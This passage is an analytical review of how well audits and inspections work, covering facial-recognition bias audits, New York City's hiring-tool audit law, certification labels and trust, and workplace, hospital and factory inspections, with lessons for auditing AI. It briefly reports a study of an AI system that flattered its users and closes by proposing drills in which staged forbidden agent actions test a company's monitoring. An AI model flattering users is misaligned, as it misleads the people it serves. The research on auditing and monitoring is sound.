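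The companies received the results in December 2017 and were publicly named in February 2018. That August, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the same photographs, which had not been shared with the companies. It also added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
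|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Chance can't explain improvements this large. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's product went from roughly 56 errors to four.

The audit probably caused much of the change. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies did so after about six months. Microsoft and IBM both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been audited, had error rates in August 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This is consistent with companies not fixing the problem unless they are audited.

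But this was not a controlled trial like the Gujarat experiment. A controlled trial would have measured all five companies in 2017 and then chosen at random which ones to name. Nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products could have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, which makes it a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit.

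IBM's case also shows the value of an independent retest. IBM tested its new version on its own copy of the benchmark and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer.

#### Companies fixed the task that auditors had tested

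A later test suggests that companies fixed what the auditors had measured and little else. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). Public audits had already covered Microsoft and Amazon for gender classification, but none had covered Clarifai. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups on which each product did best and worst.

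| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, which auditors had tested publicly at Microsoft and Amazon | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Age | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Smiling | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

Microsoft and Amazon did worse than Clarifai on both age and smiling, which suggests that they had not simply become more careful about fairness. This evidence is limited because nobody had measured those gaps before the audits, so they may have shrunk a little, and because age is harder to estimate for all three products. Still, if the company has fixed an error in heart-attack cases, the hospital's board should not conclude that it has also looked for the same error in strokes.

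### Twitter's cropping and Dutch student grants

Sometimes an organisation withdraws a system instead of repairing it. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the software that cropped their photographs seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own researchers tested it and reported in May 2021 that it departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and by 8% in favour of women. Twitter began showing whole photographs and concluded that people should decide how to crop them. This internal audit followed a public complaint, so it probably did more to help the company choose a remedy than to reveal the problem.

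In the Netherlands, the education agency DUO used a risk score to decide which students to check for falsely claiming a grant for living away from home. The score used age, type of education and distance from the parents' address, but not ethnicity. In June 2023 journalists reported that most of the students accused had a migrant background, which led DUO to stop using the score. Audits in 2024 confirmed the imbalance and gave the government figures it could use to justify repaying students. The government apologised and in November 2024 set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

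These cases are well known partly because somebody acted on them, so they make audits look more effective than they usually are. Casper and colleagues found a documented company response to only 14% of the significant risks that evaluators reported in frontier models. A fairer test would include every organisation required by law to have an audit.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides such a test. It applies to software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 5, 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use the software unless an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

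The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. US regulators generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence that a selection method may disadvantage a group, but this is a rule of thumb and not the legal definition of discrimination. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

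The ratio is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. With small groups, a low ratio can also arise by chance. If the example above involved only 100 men and 100 women, a tool that treated both alike would produce a gap that large somewhat less than one time in ten.

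Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70 complies if it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. Lawmakers expected publication to discourage bias because applicants could avoid biased tools and employers would want to avoid embarrassment.

#### How many employers published an audit

Applicants can use the audits only if they can find them. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers' websites, searching as a keen applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

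The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. The law covers a tool if the employer gives its output more weight than any other factor, so two companies can use identical software and only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and other employers may behave differently.

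Because of the law, one employer had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. That may have protected applicants from a biased tool or left them with biased human screeners, whom nobody has to audit.

#### What the published audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the first study's audits were below 0.80, but employers had good reason to hide bad results. Publishing a low ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that would cost far more than the city's fine. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the students began their search. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

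For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because an audit may report 20 ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is low. All the low ratios were for race, or for race and sex together, and none were for sex alone.

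Missing data make even these figures doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an audit finds that a tool selected 36 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90. If another 25 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women is 36 of 125, or 28.8%, and the ratio falls to 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for each group and found that 70% of the ratios would be below 0.80 in the worst case, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones. An employer therefore can't use these audits to rule out bias, though neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

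Some audits used little or no data from the employer's own hiring. The city lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use invented test data if there is too little real data. At least one auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, which tends to produce similar results for every group, whatever the real tool does.

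### Failures of design and failures of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

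Nobody has established that all 17 potential violations are real. One company can also commit several, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may be at fault. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers with published audits. The comparison is good evidence that DCWP's reviews missed problems, but we can't use it to estimate how many employers skipped the audit altogether.

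DCWP had written an enforcement workbook and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it did not use the workbook or consult the office when it judged possible violations. It relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone line, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

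The two kinds of failure can be separated by asking which problems would remain if every employer obeyed the law and DCWP caught every violation. Those problems are faults in the law's design.

| Problem | Kind of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers their tool | Design | Require employers to register every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt |
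| A very low impact ratio has no consequence under the law | Design | Set a limit that triggers an investigation |
| An audit may contain none of the employer's own data | Design | Require separate results for each employer |
| No central register of audits exists | Design | Make employers file audits with the city |
| 86% of audits lack the date when the employer first used the tool, which the rules require | Enforcement | Check each audit for required items and fine omissions |
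| Complaints go to the wrong office | Enforcement | Train operators and track each complaint |
| City staff miss faults in published audits | Enforcement | Use the workbook and technical experts |

The design failures are more serious. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but many would still rest on pooled or invented data, and a tool with a ratio of 0.50 could still pass. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That gives an employer a reason to look for an auditor who asks for little. As with the forensic DNA standard, an organisation can meet the requirements without achieving their purpose.

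Enforcement and design also affect each other. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller found that the agency could investigate without one but rarely did. Investigators could have asked employers how they used their tools, which would have exposed some false claims that the law did not apply.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because an agency that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them. Timko and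 Schmidt, who report this reply, work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

#### Whether hiring became fairer

After more than three years, nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring. The published audits can't show this because they began with the law, so there are no earlier ratios for comparison. Comparing one year with the next is also hard, because only 13 of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023 were followed by another in 2024, and some of those appeared to reuse data from the same period. A rise in an employer's ratio may reflect a change in its tool, its applicants or merely the data it gave the auditor.

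Lawmakers could have had the city collect impact ratios for a year before the law took effect, and introduce the audits a year earlier for some randomly chosen employers than for others. Researchers could then have compared the two groups. Illinois still has time to collect comparable records before its audits begin in 2028, although the audits will cover too few companies for a randomised trial.

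New York's experience doesn't show that compulsory audits must fail, because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, has weak rules on evidence and has had almost no enforcement. The law also includes none of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

### Labels and trust

Even a sound audit affects the public only if people change how they use the system. Most people will never read an audit report, so companies and regulators often propose labels or certificates instead. The evidence on whether labels change trust is mixed.

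Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people, who reported more trust in AI, and more willingness to use it, when it carried a certification label. The effect was stronger for high-stakes uses. Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews such work, concludes that labels can increase trust but don't always do so.

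People may also want certificates more than they respond to them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites surveys in which about 71% of investors who had used automated financial advice said that certification or professional titles were very important when choosing an adviser. That answer is easy to give, and it doesn't show that the same investors would check who issued the certificate.

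One explanation for the mixed results is that people already have an opinion of the system. On this theory, a label has little effect when people already trust the system. *Bridging the Communication Gap* adds that it also has little effect when they strongly distrust the system, and the effect is largest between these two extremes. If so, a badly awarded certificate would do the most damage where people are unsure, because they have the least other evidence to weigh against it.

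People who are warned about an AI system may change what they say about it without changing how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that flattered its users. Some participants saw a warning that the system tended to agree with them, and others saw one that also described the effects of this. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the system's morals by a little under 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen a warning would report less trust than one who hadn't about 55% of the time. The warnings had limited effect on how far the system's advice swayed people. A label that only disclosed that the system was an AI had no detectable effect even on people's opinions of the system.

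A named auditor's adverse finding might carry more weight than these warnings, which were not audit results. But the experiment is a reason to measure what people do as well as what they say. Many label studies measure only attitudes. For example, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) set out to compare the effects of those two words on blame, confidence and acceptance of AI in cars. None of these measures would show whether a driver relied on a good system more than on a bad one.

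More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. To test whether it does, researchers would need systems whose reliability is known and differs. Suppose nurses use one of two triage models on 100 past cases. The better model is right in 95 of them and the worse model in 80. Without certificates, the nurses follow either model 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. An auditor then certifies only the better model, and nurses who see that the worse model has no certificate follow it 60% of the time.

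Their trust now matches the model's reliability more closely, but their decisions may not improve. They accept 12 of the worse model's 20 mistakes instead of 18, but they also reject 32 of its 80 correct answers instead of 8. They know from the certificate that the model is often wrong, but they can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. The certificate would be much more useful to the hospital's board, which could use it to buy the other model, which makes 15 fewer mistakes in every 100 cases.

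## Evidence from inspections and certificates in other industries

AI audits are too new for researchers to know whether audited organisations cause less harm over several years. Researchers have had much longer to study similar work by inspectors and certifiers in factories and hospitals, where injuries and deaths are already counted.

### Safer organisations may be the ones that seek certificates

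Certified organisations often have better safety records than uncertified ones, but the certificate may not be the reason. A company that already runs a safe factory can get a certificate cheaply, so it is more likely to apply. This effect, which researchers call selection, can also make inspections look harmful, because government inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident.

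Comparing a workplace's injuries before and after an inspection doesn't reliably show whether the inspection reduced them. Injuries vary by chance, so a more ordinary year usually follows an unusually bad one, whether or not an inspector comes.

The economist David Levine (2012) described a voluntary federal safety programme in his testimony to a US House subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Its members have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but an employer needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Levine imagined 100 firms adopting the programme's methods, with no effect on injuries. Suppose each firm can expect ten injuries a year. By chance, about 46 of them will have fewer than ten in a given year, with an average of 7.3. If only those firms can join, the programme will seem to have cut injuries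 by 27%.

The best remedy is a lottery. If chance decides which workplaces get an inspection, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator picked workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), writing in *Science*, compared 409 firms that had been picked with 409 similar firms that had not. All had a single site and at least ten employees.

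Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. If both estimates are right, the average cost per injury fell by about 18%, perhaps because inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, sales or firms' chances of survival.

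Levine and colleagues' result depends on their use of workers' compensation claims to measure injuries. Most earlier studies had used the injury logs that employers keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and demand better ones, so recorded injuries can rise at a workplace that is becoming safer. An inspection doesn't change the incentive to record compensation claims.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers didn't know which firms had entered the lottery and lost, so they compared each inspected firm with one of similar size in the same industry and region. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore classes the study as non-experimental and rates its evidence on cause and effect as "moderate". The review also notes that inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected firms they inspected. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections,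 which makes a large hidden difference between the groups less likely.

The study may also understate the effect of inspections, because the threat of a visit may have made the comparison firms safer too.

### A safety certificate and injury rates

OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety, is the closest of these examples to ISO/IEC 42001. OHSAS 18001 requires procedures but sets no maximum injury rate. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certifiers, covering 1995 to 2016, with injury data for US workplaces. They found that the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones.

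They then estimated the effect of the certificate itself by matching certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, and comparing how injuries changed in each group. If a certified factory goes from ten injuries a year to seven while its match goes from ten to nine, the estimated effect is two fewer injuries a year, not three. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

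A buyer choosing between suppliers can use the certificate as a sign of safety even if the whole difference arises because careful companies are more likely to get certified. A government deciding whether to make certificates compulsory can't rely on this, because once every company needs a certificate, having one no longer shows that a company is unusually careful. Only the 20% figure matters for the government's decision, and it is less certain.

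The uncertainty arises because researchers can match workplaces only on recorded information. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year, and researchers would then attribute the effects of both to the certificate. Employers also supply the injury figures, and may count injuries differently once they are certified. Not every study of the standard has found fewer injuries.

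*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Safety and profitability improved after certification, especially at companies with complex operations in which a fault in one part quickly affects others. Many AI products share these features, so the result is mildly encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001. But these companies had also chosen to seek certification, so the improvements may not be entirely due to it.

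### Hospital accreditation and patients

US hospitals need either accreditation from an approved private body or an inspection by a state agency to receive payment from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using about 4.2 million admissions. They adjusted for differences in patients, hospitals and regions.

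| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | No, by the study's strict threshold |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | No |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | Yes |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | No |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Yes, in favour of state-inspected hospitals |

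Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality, which is a little too strong for the medical patients. Among them, accreditation was associated with four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from one to eight fewer. The difference missed the threshold for statistical significance because the researchers had made it stricter to account for testing several outcomes.

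All of these hospitals had inspections, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and can't show what would happen without any. State inspectors typically came every year, while accreditors had to come only once every three years. The effects of selection are also hard to separate from those of accreditation, since 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and most were rural. Lam and colleagues expected selection to favour accreditation, because richer hospitals can more easily afford it. That makes the small differences stronger evidence that accreditation has little advantage over state inspection, unless accredited hospitals' patients are sicker in ways the records don't capture.

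In a column for the American College of Surgeons responding to the study, Pellegrini (2019) defends accreditation, reporting that 135 of 170 published articles with a statistical analysis favoured accreditation or certification. Pellegrini also argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. But a count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and journals may be more willing to publish favourable results. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit, five reported no benefit and none reported overall harm. The studies that found lower mortality covered only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish.

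The choice of hospital accreditor seems to make little difference to patient outcomes. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared 24 outcomes at US hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those at hospitals accredited by DNV. It found a statistically significant difference in one, deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference.

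#### Patients did better while inspectors were in the building

Comparing a hospital with itself avoids much of the selection problem. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during surprise Joint Commission inspections with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Across all hospitals, Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. At major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

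*Under Scrutiny*, Miller's article from Harvard Medical School, reports that the drop in mortality during inspection weeks did not seem to come from anything the inspectors focus on, such as infections. The researchers suggest that staff were more alert. Mortality then returned to its usual level, so the visits changed how people worked only that week. Nurses could also be unusually careful while an auditor spends three days watching them use the triage model, which is a reason to check the logs from other weeks.

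### What makes factory auditors report more

Clothing and electronics brands pay for audits of the factories that supply them, and these audits sometimes fail badly. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan caught fire weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard on working conditions. Hundreds of workers died, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes that fire and analyses 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out these audits between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

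| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 2% more |
| Unannounced visit | About 3% more, but possibly chance |

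These effects are small individually, but they multiply when combined. An all-male team paid by the factory, with a member who had inspected it before, would report roughly a sixth fewer violations than a mixed-gender team new to the factory and paid by the brand. More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less than the one before.

Short and colleagues dealt with selection by comparing audits of the same factory, so a permanently dangerous factory could not distort the results. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, not by how bad it expected the factory to be. Unlike in Gujarat, no independent team rechecked the factories, so the study can't show why some auditors reported more violations. They probably missed fewer, but they could also have been recording trivial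 ones.

### Conditions that go with improvement

The evidence for surprise inspections is weaker than their reputation suggests. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 23 Danish hospitals. All 23 expected inspectors on a set date, but inspectors visited 12 of them, chosen at random, about three months early. In both groups, hospitals fully met the standards in about 96% of checks. However, the hospitals knew that the results would stay private and could not affect their accreditation, so those expecting a visit had little reason to prepare for it. The result might be different for an audit that could lead a company to lose a contract.

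Factories improved slightly more after announced audits than after unannounced ones. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) found that violations fell by 23% by the next audit if the earlier one had been announced and by 19% if it had not. The researchers suggest that advance notice makes it easier for managers to cooperate with auditors and learn from them. The published version, *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020), adds that announced audits led to greater improvement in health and safety but not in child labour. One plausible reason is that a factory with advance notice can send children home on the day of the audit.

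That suggests AI auditors should check live settings without warning, because a company can tighten a filter an hour before they arrive. They should give notice before reviewing the company's release procedure, since it can't be rebuilt in an hour and the people who understand it need time to find the records.

Better-trained auditors were associated with greater improvement as well as more findings, but mainly when the factory knew they were coming. Outside pressure mattered more. Violations fell by 22% on average, but by about 33% where the press was freer and campaign groups were more numerous by a margin similar to the difference between the Philippines and Vietnam. These figures count what auditors reported, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect better concealment.

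The best evidence on penalties comes from Kenya. For *Randomized Regulation* (2022), Bedoya, Das and Dolinger worked with the government to test a new inspection system in a trial covering all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. They divided the facilities into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets would get the new system. They randomised whole markets because closing one clinic sends its patients to another. Inspectors scored each facility in the chosen markets on patient safety, then set a deadline for improvements or recommended closure.

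Some months after the inspections ended, a separate team found that scores were 0.49 standard deviations higher in the inspected markets than in others. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen facility in an inspected market would outscore one from another market about 64% of the time. Displaying a grade from A to D at the facility made no further difference, which is a bad sign for laws like New York City's that rely on publication alone.

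A programme in Tanzania that offered clinics mentoring instead of sanctions raised scores by about half as much as the Kenyan inspections did among similar clinics, and cost at least 26 times as much per facility. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the Kenyan trial because the two programmes ran in different countries. The Kenyan trial measured compliance with the inspectors' own checklist, and the researchers had no data on infections or deaths. The largest gains were in buildings, equipment and supplies, which are expensive to fake.

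The evidence is less clear on whether audits should measure outcomes as well as procedures. Lam and colleagues suggest that accreditation may do little for patients because accreditors concentrate on staffing, policies and processes. But OHSAS 18001 also concentrates on procedures, and injuries fell after certification. One possible reason for the difference is that procedures help only when somebody notices a failure, and factory managers learn of injuries sooner than hospitals learn of deaths after discharge.

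### How far the comparison with AI holds

The comparison is fairly good for ordinary AI products with many users. Suppose the triage company's 80 hospital customers each treat 200 heart-attack patients a year, and 1% of those patients wait dangerously long because of the model or how staff use it. An outside body could audit 40 of the hospitals, chosen at random, and leave the other 40 until the following year. If audits had no effect, each group would have about 80 dangerous delays. If audits halved the number, the difference would be obvious within a year. If they reduced it by 9%, as inspections did for injuries in California, the audited group would have about 73 delays, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Detecting an effect that small would take more hospitals or several years.

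Safety fixes may not last as long in AI products as in factories. A factory inspected in 1998 probably had many of the same machines in 2003, so a guard fitted after the inspection could still prevent injuries, but a fix to one version of an AI model may be lost in the next. Changes to how a company tests and approves its releases should last longer, so the evidence on management standards is more relevant to AI than the evidence on repairs. A trial of AI audits should therefore follow the organisation through several versions of its product.

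There are too few frontier developers for a trial of this kind. Suppose 12 developers took part, each with a 10% chance of a severe incident in any year, and outside audits halved that chance for six of them. After five years, the audited group would have had at least as many incidents as the unaudited group in about 31% of trials. The real chance of a catastrophe is presumably much lower than 10% a year, so a real trial would be even less informative. Comparing developers that volunteer for audits with those that refuse would bring back the selection problem, and there would be hardly any similar companies to match.

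The older studies also measured fairly common harms, and the rate of such harms was a poor guide to the risk of disaster at Texas City. Likewise, even a large fall in everyday errors by AI systems would be weak evidence about the severe risks that developers' safety frameworks cover.

AI has no equivalent of the workers' compensation claim, an outcome that an outside body records in the same way for every company, audited or not. Incident reports are unsuitable because a company that searches its logs harder will find more incidents. For frontier developers, a more practical measure might be how well their safeguards perform in drills. Outside testers could stage 200 harmless but forbidden actions by AI agents inside each company, without telling the monitoring staff when, and count how many the company detects within a day. If the share rose from 60% to 80% after an audit, the increase would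 be too large to attribute to chance. The testers would have to invent new actions for each drill, or the company could learn to catch only the old ones.
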